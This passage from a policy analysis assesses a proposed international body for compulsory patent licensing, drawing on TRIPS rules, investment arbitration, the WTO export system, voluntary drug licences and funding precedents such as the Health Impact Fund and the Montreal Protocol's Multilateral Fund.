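Some conditions that the article does not discuss would also affect the GIJI. Article 31(c) limits a licence to the purpose for which the government granted it, and Article 31(g) requires that a licence can be ended once the circumstances that led to it no longer exist and are unlikely to return. A ten-year licence would therefore need a way to end early. Companies do fight over such details. Make Medicines Affordable's *Colombia Secures Landmark Ruling on HIV Drug Access* (2026) reports that two firms challenged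 the duration of a Colombian licence before a regional court and lost.

For semiconductor technology, Article 31(c) allows licences only for public non-commercial use or to remedy conduct that a court or agency has found anti-competitive. So a GIJI meant to cover all kinds of inventions could not license a patented chip design for sale in shops just because the chips were too expensive.

If a country did break TRIPS, another GIJI member would find it awkward to bring a case, because it would already have accepted the GIJI's procedures as fair. A state outside the GIJI could bring a case without that awkwardness.

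### Claims under investment treaties

Investment treaties are a greater risk, because a company can bring a claim itself. In these agreements, usually between two countries, each state promises to protect the other's investors. An analysis in IP-Watch (2017) counted more than 3,000 international agreements that let foreign investors bring disputes against states. Many such agreements treat patents as investments.

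The authors think a claim of outright expropriation would fail, because the company would keep its patent. They are less sure about "indirect expropriation", in which a state lets the owner keep the property but takes away most of its benefit. The law on this was unsettled when they wrote, and they accept that a tribunal might order compensation.

They are more confident that GIJI licences would survive claims of unfair treatment, because the procedure is careful. That confidence may be misplaced, because careful procedure only partly answers a company's complaint that the rules have changed. The South Centre (2021), an organisation of developing countries, describes denial of "fair and equitable treatment" as the broadest and most frequent investor claim. Tribunals have sometimes taken the phrase to cover a company's legitimate expectation of a stable legal and business environment.

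The American drug maker Eli Lilly lost a claim against Canada over patents, but IP-Watch notes that the tribunal expressly declined to call the claim frivolous. The tribunal also never questioned whether investors could challenge patent laws that comply with TRIPS. By contrast, *Legality of a TRIPS Waiver for COVID-19 Vaccines under International Investment Law* concludes that investors would struggle to win claims over measures taken under a waiver of patent rules, but it advises states to add safeguards to their treaties.

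Whether a patent holder can seek compensation for a compulsory licence depends largely on which investment treaties the country has signed. Treaties that the United States concluded after publishing a new model treaty in 2004 exclude TRIPS-compliant compulsory licences from the right to compensation for expropriation, according to Kluwer Patent Blog's *TRIPS COVID-19 Waiver, Patent Breaking and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2021). Under other treaties, patent holders may be able to claim adequate compensation, but they cannot use the treaty to stop the licence.

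A company may be able to influence a government just by threatening a legal claim. In 2016 Colombia was considering steps that could have led to a compulsory licence for Glivec, a leukaemia drug made by the Swiss company Novartis. The drug cost about $15,000 a year, nearly twice the country's income per person. The Transnational Institute's *Novartis vs Colombia* recounts that the company formally threatened in April to take Colombia to arbitration. Novartis argued that cutting the price to the level of generics amounted to indirect expropriation and violated its legitimate expectations of stable patent rules.

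In June the government issued a resolution that dealt only with lowering the price, which was to fall by nearly half, according to AJMC's *Colombia Takes a Stand on Price of Novartis' Leukemia Drug* (2016). Public Eye's *Glivec in Colombia* attributes the lack of a licence to pressure from Novartis. Public Eye is a campaign group and its explanation is an inference, but it fits the sequence of events.

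The price of Glivec fell after a compulsory licence became possible, and the government never had to issue one, which is consistent with the GIJI proposal. But Novartis did not volunteer the cut. Public Eye's *Compulsory licensing in Colombia* describes how the company went to the Colombian courts to overturn it. Price regulation, backed by the government's legal authority, seems to have achieved at least part of what the threat of a licence is meant to achieve under the GIJI proposal.

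To reduce the risk of arbitration, the IILJ text proposes that every state joining the GIJI declare that licences granted under a GIJI decision cannot give rise to claims under its investment treaties. Pairs of members could also sign separate agreements about particular treaties. These measures would not cover treaties with countries outside the GIJI, and a company can sometimes gain the protection of such a treaty by incorporating in one of those countries. The text therefore proposes that the GIJI pay any award against a state that had followed its rules.

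That promise would protect a poor country's budget, but the company would still receive the money. In the example, suppose the company expects $20 million from the GIJI and thinks it has an even chance of winning another $40 million in arbitration. Before legal costs, a licence would then be worth $40 million to it on average. The threshold would rise from 64% to 90%, whether the country or the GIJI paid the award. Declarations that prevent claims would preserve the threat much better than a promise to pay them.

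### What a patent licence leaves out

The example assumes that rival manufacturers can start production as soon as they have a licence. Patent law helps them somewhat because, under TRIPS, an applicant must describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out. But that description won't contain what the company later learns about making the product reliably and cheaply, and the company may keep that knowledge as a trade secret.

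ECTA (2025), a European association of intellectual property practitioners, says a patent is sometimes difficult or impossible to use without the relevant know-how, yet the new European law does not oblige anyone to disclose trade secrets in a crisis. The European Parliament's *Union compulsory licensing of patents for crisis management* describes the final compromise as largely favouring rights-holders and says that protected know-how remains confidential. If the European Union would not force disclosure in an emergency, a GIJI that needs the consent of the same governments is unlikely to get a stronger power.

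The proposed alternative of paying the patent holder extra to cooperate could work, but the patent holder would be the only seller of its know-how and could ask a high price. Extra payments would also give the firm more reason to hold out. If it expects $10 million of profit for its help on top of $20 million in compensation, the threshold in the example rises to 75%.

Secrecy can weaken the threat even without such a payment. If the firm is confident that nobody can copy the product during the licence, it can keep selling at $100 and earn $90 million as before. It would also collect the compensation, unless the GIJI made payment depend on licensed manufacturers' sales.

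Medicines face a further obstacle, because regulators may be unable to approve a generic while the original company has exclusive rights over its test data. The preamble to the European Union regulation says that these rights could prevent the effective use of a compulsory licence, and that pharmaceutical law should suspend them for the licensed manufacturer. A GIJI licence that covered only patents would leave the data rights in place.

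Somebody also has to build or adapt a factory. Suppose this costs $90 million and the manufacturer has to recover the money in one year from 9 million customers. It must then add $10 to the price, which brings it to $20 and excludes everybody who can pay only $15. Over ten years, with the same number of customers each year, it would need to add only $1, ignoring interest. Under the proposal, the length of a licence therefore depends partly on the manufacturer's return. A manufacturer may still hesitate if the patent holder could cut its own price as soon as the factory opens.

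In a country with a tenth as many customers, the same factory would add $10 to the price even if its cost were spread over ten years. It would make sense to share a factory with other countries, but TRIPS requires production under a compulsory licence to be mainly for the domestic market, except under a special procedure for exporting medicines. Lenacapavir is an easier case because Gilead already has licensees, although a Brazilian licence might not release them from their agreement to sell only in the listed countries.

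## What happened when the WTO loosened patent rules for medicines

WTO members have relaxed or clarified their patent rules for medicines three times since 2001. They confirmed that governments may override patents to protect health, created a way to export the resulting copies to countries without drug factories, and made an exception for COVID-19 vaccines. Only one country has ever received medicine through the export system, and no government has reported using the vaccine exception. Patents may not have been the main obstacle, the exceptions may have been too hard to use, or companies may have given way before anyone needed a licence. The GIJI's designers expect their own licences to stay rare for that last reason, but no institution like the GIJI has ever threatened to license a drug company's patents.

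### The Doha Declaration

Combination therapy for HIV reached rich countries in 1996, and the death rate there fell by 84% within four years. The treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient a year, which poor countries could not pay. *A one-time-only combination* (Weber and Mills, 2010) describes the fight that followed. In 1998 a group of mostly multinational drug companies sued South Africa over a law on access to medicines, claiming it violated TRIPS. The lawsuit angered campaigners around the world. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the American government threatened to license Bayer's antibiotic ciprofloxacin without consulting the company. The government withdrew the threat, but it had weakened its case against poor countries that wanted to do the same for AIDS drugs.

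WTO ministers adopted the Doha Declaration that November. They agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent members" from protecting public health (quoted in MSF's *The Doha Declaration gives primacy to public health*). They also left each government to decide what counts as a national emergency, in which it can skip the usual request to the patent holder. In *The Doha Ministerial Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health on its Twentieth Anniversary*, Syam, Munoz, Correa and colleagues (2021) say the Declaration's main contribution was to reaffirm powers governments already had under TRIPS.

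That reaffirmation seems to have helped. Indian companies were already making cheap copies of HIV drugs, because India did not have to grant patents on pharmaceutical products until 2005, but patents in other countries kept many of these copies out. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Trade Organization Members Embark on Review of the TRIPS Agreement* credits the Declaration with helping to create a global market for them. The Indian company Cipla offered treatment for about $350 per person in 2001, and according to Weber and Mills, the price of first-generation treatment has fallen by 99% since 2000. It is hard to say how much of this the Declaration caused, since Indian patent law had already made the copies possible.

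Compulsory licences stayed rare. By the end of 2008, fewer than 12 countries had issued one for medicine to distribute at home. Thailand's experience may have discouraged other countries. After it issued a compulsory licence for an HIV drug that belonged to Abbott Laboratories, the company refused to launch several newer drugs there. The United States also put Thailand on its Priority Watch List, which names countries whose protection of intellectual property it considers poor. The Declaration didn't protect Thailand from either response, because neither required a case at the WTO.

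### Exporting under a compulsory licence

The Declaration also left a problem unsolved for countries without drug factories. They had nobody to license, because production under a compulsory licence had to be mainly for the domestic market. In August 2003 WTO members agreed a waiver that lets a manufacturer in one country make a patented drug under a compulsory licence and export all of it to another. The waiver became permanent in January 2017 as Article 31bis of TRIPS.

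The importing government first tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much. Unless it is one of the least developed countries, it must also show that it cannot make the drug itself. If the drug is patented there, the government grants a compulsory licence. The exporting government then grants its own compulsory licence, limited to the amount needed, and makes sure the patent holder is paid. The manufacturer has to mark the pills so that nobody can secretly resell them in richer markets. No WTO body has to approve these steps.

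The WTO's *Annual Report on Notifications and Other Information Flows* (2026) lists all five notifications that governments had made under the system by the end of 2025. Rwanda and Canada each made one in 2007. In 2021, Bolivia made two and Antigua and Barbuda made one. Only the 2007 notifications led to a shipment.

Rwanda's drug was a pill combining three HIV medicines, made by Apotex, a Canadian generic drug company. The dates below come from Weber and Mills and from Canada's October 2010 account to the WTO, which KEI, a group that campaigns on intellectual property, published in full.

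| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | Apotex agrees to make the pill |
| September 2005 | Canada's cabinet adds it to the list of drugs eligible for export |
| Mid-2006 | Canada's health regulator approves it |
| July 2007 | Rwanda tells the WTO that it wants 15.6 million tablets |
| September 2007 | Canada grants the licence |
| May 2008 | Apotex announces that it has won Rwanda's public tender |
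| September 2008 | Apotex ships 6,785,000 tablets |
| September 2009 | Apotex ships another 7,628,000 |

The whole process took four years and nine months. The Canadian HIV/AIDS Legal Network gives the dose as two tablets a day, so the two shipments together were enough to treat just under 20,000 people for a year.

Canada told the WTO that this case was a success. Its licensing procedure took just over two months, from Apotex's letters to the patent holders in July 2007 to the licence in September. Canada attributed the delays to the year that passed before any country asked for the drug and to Rwanda's tender, which took eight months.

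This calculation makes the procedure look faster than it was. It omits the nine months before the cabinet listed the drug and the roughly six months that Apotex says it spent in informal talks with patent holders before any country had come forward. The licence, *CAMR Authorization*, covers nine patents. Four firms owned the relevant patents, and three of them would not license Apotex without further conditions.

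Canadian law added requirements beyond the WTO's. A licence lasted only two years, and the manufacturer could not renew it to ship more than the original amount. Apotex also had to name the importing country and the maximum quantity before Rwanda had chosen a supplier, so it could have obtained the licence without getting the order. To compete with Indian companies, it charged only for the ingredients. A representative of Canada's generic manufacturers told Weber and Mills that it was hard to imagine "any sane generic company" trying again.

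In 2021, Bolivia tried to use the loosened rules to have Biolyse Pharma, a Canadian company, make Johnson & Johnson's single-dose COVID-19 vaccine. Testimony to the House of Commons of Canada put the contract at 15 million doses in one passage and 50 million in another. *Canada's Political Choices Restrain Vaccine Equity* (2021) reports that the request stalled at the first step because no COVID-19 vaccine was on Canada's list of eligible products. According to KEI's *Bolivia seeks to import COVID-19 vaccines from Biolyse*, Canadian officials would not tell the company whether they would add one, or when. Canada told Bolivia it would keep working towards a consensus at the WTO. Biolyse still had no licence a year after its agreement with Bolivia.

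Even with a licence, Biolyse might not have produced the doses, because it would still have needed regulatory approval and the know-how to make another company's vaccine. Because Canada refused to decide, nobody found out whether Biolyse could have done it.

### The COVID-19 waiver

India and South Africa had made a much broader request in October 2020. They wanted WTO members to suspend several parts of TRIPS altogether, arguing that Article 31bis was too cumbersome for developing countries in a pandemic. *Beyond Compulsory Licensing* (Liu, 2023) describes the dispute. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, while Germany opposed the proposal under two successive chancellors. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, warned that a waiver would discourage others from taking big risks and start a scramble for scarce ingredients, and that inexperienced manufacturers might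 make unsafe vaccines.

WTO rules allow three quarters of the members to approve a waiver by vote if consensus fails. Members instead negotiated a compromise, which ministers adopted in June 2022.

| | What India and South Africa asked for | What members agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Those for preventing, containing and treating COVID-19 | Vaccines only |
| Rights affected | Patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information, which includes trade secrets | Patents, mainly by lifting the limit on exports under a compulsory licence |
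| Clinical trial data | Part of the general suspension | A clarification that protecting the data need not block licensed production |
| Duration | Three years, in the revised request of May 2021 | Until June 2027 |

A government that uses the decision must tell the WTO. The WTO's list of such communications was empty at the end of 2025, three and a half years after the decision.

This is weak evidence against the original request. The compromise came in 2022, more than twenty months after India and South Africa first asked, and it did not require any company to share its know-how. A broad waiver in late 2020 might have done more, or it might have failed for the reasons Bourla gave.

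The formal position had hardly changed by 2026. In February, South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) called the export system "practically unused". Twenty-five WTO members had not accepted Article 31bis, although they can still rely on the 2003 waiver. Members keep extending the deadline for accepting the article, and the South Centre wants them to investigate why the system is so little used.

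A recent change may make licensing riskier. WTO law recognises a "non-violation complaint", in which a government argues that another has deprived it of a benefit it could expect from an agreement, even though no rule was broken. Members had suspended such complaints for TRIPS since 1995, and only the United States and Switzerland had expressed reservations about continuing the suspension. Their ministerial conference in Cameroon ended on 30 March 2026 without renewing it. South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) argues that the complaints remain unavailable until members agree on how they would work. If that argument fails, a country that met every condition in Article 31 could still face a case over a compulsory licence. The GIJI's designers worked hard to comply with Article 31, but compliance would then protect its members less than the designers assumed.

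### The duty to encourage technology transfer

One TRIPS provision, Article 66.2, deals directly with the know-how a patent licence leaves out. It requires developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, so that those countries can build "a sound and viable technological base". Since 2003, developed countries have had to report each year on what they are doing to comply.

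According to the WTO's review of these reports, only thirteen members reported programmes in 2025, the lowest number since reporting began and below the average of 16.6. Canada, the European Union, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and the United States have reported every year, while Iceland never has. The totals somewhat understate European activity because they leave out national contributions to programmes that the European Union runs as a whole.

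The number of reports is a poor measure of how much technology reached anyone. A government can also meet its duty without any technology being transferred, by offering a tax break that no company takes up. According to the South Centre, implementation of the article has been deadlocked for years. The G-90, a coalition of African, Caribbean, Pacific and least developed countries, has proposed a list of incentives that rich states could choose from, such as insuring companies against the risks of a project in a poor country or favouring bidders for public contracts who include a plan to transfer technology. Although the list would be voluntary, the WTO's General Council reached no decision on it in December 2025.

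A GIJI would need more than this. Its licences would be most useful with the patent holder's help, and in 30 years under Article 66.2, poor countries have had no way to get that help from any particular company.

### Licences that companies grant themselves

While governments argued about exceptions, some companies licensed their drugs voluntarily. Many of these deals go through the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body that obtains licences from patent holders and passes them on to generic manufacturers. In November 2021 Pfizer used it to license Paxlovid, its COVID-19 pill, for sale in 95 countries with about half the world's population.

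Liu considers the Pfizer agreement an effective alternative to the waiver, but does not think voluntary licences alone can meet poor countries' needs. In Liu's view, companies are more willing to share a new drug on a not-for-profit basis if they could otherwise face a compulsory licence. Pressure from activist shareholders may also encourage them to do so.

Gilead licensed lenacapavir directly to its six manufacturers, only weeks after trial results showed how well the drug worked. The 120 countries include all those with the highest rates of HIV, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Human Progress' *Gilead agrees to allow generic version of groundbreaking HIV shot*. The price of $40 a year came later, in two agreements with Indian manufacturers. *A Revolution in HIV/AIDS Treatment* (Velasquez, 2025) dates these agreements to September 2025.

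Gilead says that, until the generic companies can meet demand, it will supply poorer countries supported by the main international HIV programmes. *Broader access urged for affordable HIV drug* reports that Gilead hoped to reach 2 million people in three years. The Access to Medicine Foundation, which assesses drug companies' policies towards poorer countries, had expected generics in 2027, so the supplies that reached Zambia in 2026 were slightly early. If Gilead comes close to its target, voluntary licensing of this one drug will have reached far more people than the export system ever has.

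But the licences exclude many countries. Make Medicines Affordable lists 14 in Latin America, including Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. China, Algeria, Iran and Iraq are also excluded. Among the excluded countries, Argentina, Mexico and Peru hosted trials of the drug, as Brazil did (MSF, 2026).

Health Policy Watch's *New HIV Frontier* (2026) reports that companies have routinely left Brazil out of licences for HIV drugs because it counts as an upper-middle-income country. Brazil's health minister, Alexandre Padilha, told an AIDS conference in July that Gilead wanted ten times the price that Indonesia and Thailand pay. But his ministry also said that Gilead had turned down $400, which is already ten times the generic price of $40. Either those two countries pay more than $40 or one of the figures is imprecise.

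### Two explanations for the low use

Canada's explanation is that few countries needed the export system. They had other sources of cheap medicine, including new international purchasing schemes, and a system that depends on requests can't be used until a government makes one. Rwanda fits this account rather well, since it already imported generic versions of the medicine, according to MSF (reported in Cronin, 2007). The poorest WTO members also often have fewer patents to override, because a grace period, currently set to end in July 2034, exempts them from having to grant patents under TRIPS.

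Drug companies go further and say the real barrier is a lack of clinics and health workers. Weber and Mills accept that both are scarce but see no need to choose between providing them and providing medicines. Brazil made HIV drugs under compulsory licences and distributed them through its health programmes, and health workers think people are more willing to take an HIV test if treatment is available.

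Weber and Mills blame the low use mainly on fear. Several developing countries told MSF that they did not want to identify themselves to the WTO because of pressure from drug companies and the World Bank. The export system requires a government to announce its plans before it receives any medicine, which gives opponents time to respond. Companies could also put pressure on exporting countries. Brian Masse, a Canadian member of parliament, said that Bayer had contacted him to get certain drugs taken off the list of eligible medicines. Governments interested in Biolyse's vaccines also complained about the procedure. KEI researcher Abinader said in Pink Sheet's *Canadian Firm Scathing On Obstacles To Compulsory Licensing* that all the other governments his group approached had found the WTO's import rules too cumbersome.

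Canada's explanation is reasonable for older HIV drugs, because Indian companies could usually supply them without an export licence. It is much weaker for COVID-19 vaccines, because Bolivia needed them, had a willing manufacturer and had formally notified the WTO, but Canada did not take the remaining step.

Canada's argument is also likely to get weaker. Since 2005 India has had to grant patents on new medicines, so a poor country can no longer count on an Indian company being free to copy a recent drug. Lenacapavir reached Zambia as a cheap generic because Gilead allowed it. If Gilead had refused, countries without factories might have had to rely on the export system that has worked only once.

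### Whether the threat did the work

If the threat of a compulsory licence was making companies give way, they would probably have cut prices or offered voluntary licences soon after a government took its first steps towards issuing one. If the power to issue these licences was too hard to use, governments would have given up and patients would have gone without the medicines.

The clearest evidence that the threat works is still the price cut for the leukaemia drug Glivec in Colombia, though Novartis fought the cut in court. Pfizer's and Gilead's licences are harder to interpret. Pfizer signed while WTO members were arguing about the waiver, which fits Liu's view that the threat encourages sharing, but shareholders were also pressing the company. Gilead could expect terrible publicity if it kept such an effective drug from African countries, and it was giving up little profit there.

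Patent holders have shown few signs of fearing compulsory licences under the export system. After Canada licensed the pill for Rwanda, Apotex asked the patent holders for voluntary licences to supply other countries too. Apotex reported that they would not even discuss it, though companies that feared more compulsory licences might have offered terms.

Part of the reason may be that two governments have to act. In the earlier example, a firm that expected $20 million in compensation would cut its price only if it put the chance of a licence above 64%. If the importing and exporting governments decide independently and are equally likely to go ahead, each would have to be about 80% likely to act, since 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64. If each is only 50% likely to act, the chance of a licence is 25%, which is too low for the firm to cut its price.

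A GIJI could improve those odds if a single vote authorised licences in both countries. But its licences would be for countries where an invention spreads too slowly, and an exporter like Canada would usually already have the drug. The GIJI's rules would therefore need to cover exporters explicitly, and Canada's legislature would still have to pass a law that did not repeat the old list of eligible drugs.

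Brazil does not need to import generic lenacapavir if its own manufacturers can make it, and its record of licensing HIV drugs should make a threat to license this one believable. But Prange de Oliveira reported in November 2026 that hundreds of thousands of Brazilians still could not get the injection. Gilead may doubt that the government will issue a license this time. It may also fear that a low price in Brazil would lead Mexico, Argentina and Colombia to demand the same. If so, refusing to lower the price could be worth more to Gilead than the whole Brazilian market.

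## How the sharing would be paid for

If the GIJI authorised a licence for lenacapavir in Brazil, its member states would have to compensate Gilead. Rich governments have a bad record of keeping promises to pay for things that mainly benefit poorer countries. In 1970 they agreed to work towards giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and in 2025 they gave 0.26%. Yet since 1991 they have kept refilling a fund that helps poorer countries protect the ozone layer. Anyone who proposes a fund for sharing technology has to explain why governments would treat it like the ozone fund rather than the aid target.

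### A reserve for compensation

The GIJI would need a fairly small regular budget for staff and meetings, and a much larger reserve of pledges for compensation, modelled on the World Bank's.

If compensation for one product in one country comes to $20 million a year, as in the earlier example, a ten-year licence would cost $200 million. If members had pledged $5 billion and paid in a fifth of it, the GIJI would have $1 billion, enough for five such licences. It would have to ask governments for more of the money they had pledged before it could fund a sixth licence.

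Buchanan, Cole and Keohane expect licences to be rare, so they think the money would mainly make the threat believable. A correction marked on the IILJ text adds that any actual licence would still require "substantial compensation".

### Paying companies for better health

The Health Impact Fund would spend its money every year. As Pogge (2009), in *The Health Impact Fund and Its Justification by Appeal to Human Rights*, describes it, a company could choose to register a new medicine with the fund. For ten years it would sell the medicine wherever people need it, at no more than the lowest feasible cost of making and distributing it. After that, it would let other manufacturers copy the medicine free of charge. In return, the company would receive a payment each year for the ten years:

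payment = the year's fund × (the product's health gains ÷ the health gains of all registered products)

The unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. The fund would compare patients' health with what they could have expected from the medicines that existed before the new one.

In an invented example, the fund has $6 billion to pay out, and the three registered products together produce 12 million QALYs. The fund therefore pays $500 per QALY. The next year a new vaccine is registered and adds 3 million QALYs, so the rate falls to $400.

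| Product | QALYs gained each year | Payment before the vaccine joins | Payment after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria drug | 2 million | $1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Tuberculosis drug | 4 million | $2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Heart drug | 6 million | $3 billion | $2.4 billion |
| New vaccine | 3 million | None | $1.2 billion |

The rate adjusts itself, so governments do not have to guess the right price for a QALY. A generous rate leads more companies to register, which lowers it. If the rate is too low, companies keep their new drugs out, and it rises as older products leave.

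A compulsory licence can lower a drug's price, but it gives nobody a reason to train the nurse who injects it. The Health Impact Fund would give the drug's maker a reason by paying it for the health gained. At $500 per QALY, a treatment that gives a farmer two extra QALYs would earn the company $1,000, the same as it would earn for giving a banker two. It would be worth spending $300 to reach the farmer, but not $1,500. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns raised this problem about patients in remote areas. Incentives for Global Health's *A Response From The Authors Of The Health Impact Fund* (2011) answers that a health ministry or charity could cover the difference, and that this would cost much less than buying a patented drug at full price.

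Pogge thinks $6 billion a year is a reasonable minimum. Governments representing a third of the world's income could raise it by contributing 0.03% of their national income.

### The dispute over the Health Impact Fund

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane criticised the fund's first version, Patent 2, which required companies to give up their ordinary patent rights. They argued that because the scheme is voluntary, it achieves nothing unless companies join, and that a company will join only if it trusts both the funding and the measurements.

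They doubt that governments would keep providing the money, because of how few have met the aid target promised in 1970. By 2007, only five small European countries were exceeding it, and American aid stood at 0.16% of national income. A company that starts work on a malaria drug today might need ten years to develop it and would then collect payments for another ten. It would depend on governments to keep paying two decades from now, when other uses for the money will probably seem more urgent.

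Incentives for Global Health, the organisation behind the fund, replies that the money is not aid. People in rich countries already pay for drug research through high prices, insurance premiums and taxes, and the fund would replace some of that spending. This argument is good for a heart drug that rich countries would otherwise buy at patent prices. It is weaker for a malaria drug, on which the fund would save them very little. The savings may also go to patients and insurers while the finance ministry pays the contribution. A later version of the plan gives rich countries a more direct reason to join, because companies could keep charging patent prices in any rich country that did not contribute.

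When a disease declines, experts may not agree on how much of the decline is due to a new drug rather than cleaner water, the decline of another disease or a change in how people live. The fund's assessors would also have a motive to understate health gains so that the fund pays less.

The formula largely deals with the second part. Because the fund divides a fixed sum, halving every product's measured gains would leave every payment the same. The motive to understate gains could return if the fund adopted the maximum rate that Pogge suggests as an option. With a ceiling of $450 per QALY, the three original products would receive $5.4 billion and the other $600 million would roll over to later years. Understating their gains by a tenth would then hold back another $540 million, and governments could use the unspent money as an excuse to contribute less.

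Working out what caused a health gain remains hard. Pogge would combine clinical trials, sales figures and disease statistics, and would trace randomly chosen packets to the patients who use them. He accepts that early estimates would be rough, but thinks random errors would do little harm as long as companies could not exploit them. A company might still inflate its results, for instance by bribing officials in a remote district to report cures that never happened. In the example, 3 million invented QALYs would cost the malaria company $200 million, as much as the new vaccine did. Rival companies would therefore have a strong reason to report suspicious figures if they noticed them.

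Pogge and his co-author Jake Hirsch-Allen conceded in the 2011 reply that measuring health gains and attracting long-term money were serious challenges. The Health Impact Fund's *HIF pilot proposal* (2021) suggested a smaller competition, with $60 million to $200 million for companies that improved health with drugs, vaccines or delivery methods they had already patented. The fund's website still describes a pilot as "an important first step" (Health Impact Fund). Academics Stand Against Poverty, which Pogge leads, also proposes an African version called the Ubuntu Health Impact Fund, which would reward manufacturers that supply medicines at a non-profit price (ASAP's *Global Health*). A pilot could show whether the measurements work, but it would show much less about whether governments would pay $6 billion every year for decades.

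### Whether the GIJI could rely on its pledges

The GIJI's designers think the funding objection doesn't apply to their institution. Under their plan, a company only has to believe that it might soon lose its monopoly, whereas Pogge's plan requires it to believe in a reward many years away. The designers also point out that governments already make large conditional commitments to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis.

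The difference in scale is real, but the World Bank is a good precedent only if the GIJI almost never issues a licence. Governments have promised the Bank a great deal of money as the reserve portion of their subscriptions, but it has never had to call on that money because its borrowers nearly always repay. A GIJI would not get back the money it paid to patent holders, so its members would have to refill the reserve after a run of licences.

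The bills might also arrive when governments were short of money, since many countries could ask for licences at once in a pandemic, just as the pandemic strained the finances of the governments that had promised to pay. Britain met the 0.7% target from 2013 to 2020 and wrote it into law in 2015. According to the UK government's *Statistics on International Development Provisional UK ODA Spend 2025*, it cut aid to 0.5% from 2021, citing the damage that COVID-19 had done to the public finances. It now plans to cut aid further, to 0.3% by 2027, to pay for more defence.

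An unreliable reserve could make a company more afraid of a licence, because it would expect less compensation. In the earlier example, if the company expects $10 million instead of $20 million, the chance of a licence at which it would cut its price falls from 64% to 56%. But TRIPS requires adequate payment, so a GIJI that had run out of money would probably stop authorising licences. A company that noticed this might lower its estimate of the chance from 70% to 30%, and then it would keep its high price. The funding objection therefore applies to the GIJI too, although the GIJI would need less money than the Health Impact Fund and could keep operating for longer on promises.

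### The fund that donors kept refilling

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It pays the extra cost of complying with the treaty. For example, it can help a refrigerator factory pay for new machinery, worker training, and the patents and royalties for a replacement chemical. It covers more than the GIJI's reserve, which would pay mainly for the right to use an invention.

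A technical panel estimates what developing countries will need, and the treaty's members then agree on a three-year budget. The first budget, for 1991–1993, was $160 million. The Multilateral Fund lists budgets between $450 million and $573 million for every period from 1994 to 2023, and $965 million for 2024–2026.

The $965 million overstates how much new money donors gave. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*, about $429 million of it was to come from earlier dues and other sources, and about $11 million from interest. New contributions came to $175.2 million a year, or $525.6 million in all, which is close to the usual level. Members were due to negotiate the 2027–2029 budget in November 2026 (IISD). EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that they approved $695 million at their meeting in Kigali. That could mean more or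 less new money than last time, depending on how much the fund carries over.

In two rounds in 2025, the fund approved 286 projects in 101 countries, and one global project, at a cost of $138.2 million (Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025)). Most dealt with two families of chemicals used in cooling: HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and HFCs, which replaced them but warm the climate. Countries have now phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) credits the fund with much of the treaty's success. The treaty's binding timetables and the arrival of affordable substitutes also helped, and their effects are hard to separate from the fund's.

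Donors had their own reasons to pay. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer, in rich countries as well as poor ones. Rich countries could not solve the problem by cutting only their own emissions, because China and India were about to make many more refrigerators. Both held off joining until rich countries agreed in 1990 to create the fund. Some companies in donor countries also stood to profit from selling the replacement chemicals.

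The Multilateral Fund was also cheap: its budgets from 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion, even counting carried-over money twice. The Health Impact Fund would need almost that much every year. A GIJI that issued few licences would be closer in size to the Multilateral Fund, but most of its donors would gain less from a licence in Brazil than they did from saving the ozone layer.

### Vaccines that arrived late

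COVAX pooled money to buy COVID-19 vaccines. The World Health Organization (WHO) ran it with Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine research. Rich countries could buy doses through COVAX with their own money, and donors would pay for the doses that went to 92 lower-income countries and territories. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

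| Date | Doses delivered |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | First shipment, 600,000 doses to Ghana |
| Early July 2021 | About 100 million |
| Early September 2021 | About 240 million |
| Mid-January 2022 | 1 billion |
| End of 2023, when COVAX closed | Nearly 2 billion |

COVAX came close to its target, but two years late. In the first year, when vaccines were scarce, it delivered less than half of what it had planned.

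Late funding was part of the cause. By the end of 2020 COVAX had raised about $2.4 billion for the poorer countries, but rich governments had already signed contracts for much of the next year's production. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. India restricted vaccine exports in March 2021, during a severe outbreak at home, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. Rich countries later donated surplus doses, often at short notice and sometimes close to expiry, which made it hard for clinics to use them.

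Most rich countries bought vaccines directly for their own citizens instead of relying on COVAX. They had no such option with the ozone layer, which a country cannot protect for its own citizens alone. COVAX could not stop its richest supporters from bidding against it, and extra donations in late 2021 could not put it ahead of buyers who had ordered a year earlier.

### Trading virus samples for vaccines

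The WHO's Pandemic Agreement is an attempt to settle, before a pandemic starts, who gets medical supplies first. The World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, adopted it on 20 May 2025 (WHO). Countries that find a dangerous virus or bacterium would quickly share samples and genetic data. In exchange, manufacturers that take part would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their production of vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

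If the participating companies made 10 billion vaccine doses in a year, the WHO would have access to 2 billion, of which at least 1 billion would be free. It would get them as they were made, without waiting for rich countries to finish buying.

Poor countries have used samples to bargain before. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO's laboratories because companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement under which companies using the WHO's influenza network contribute money and promise supplies for a pandemic.

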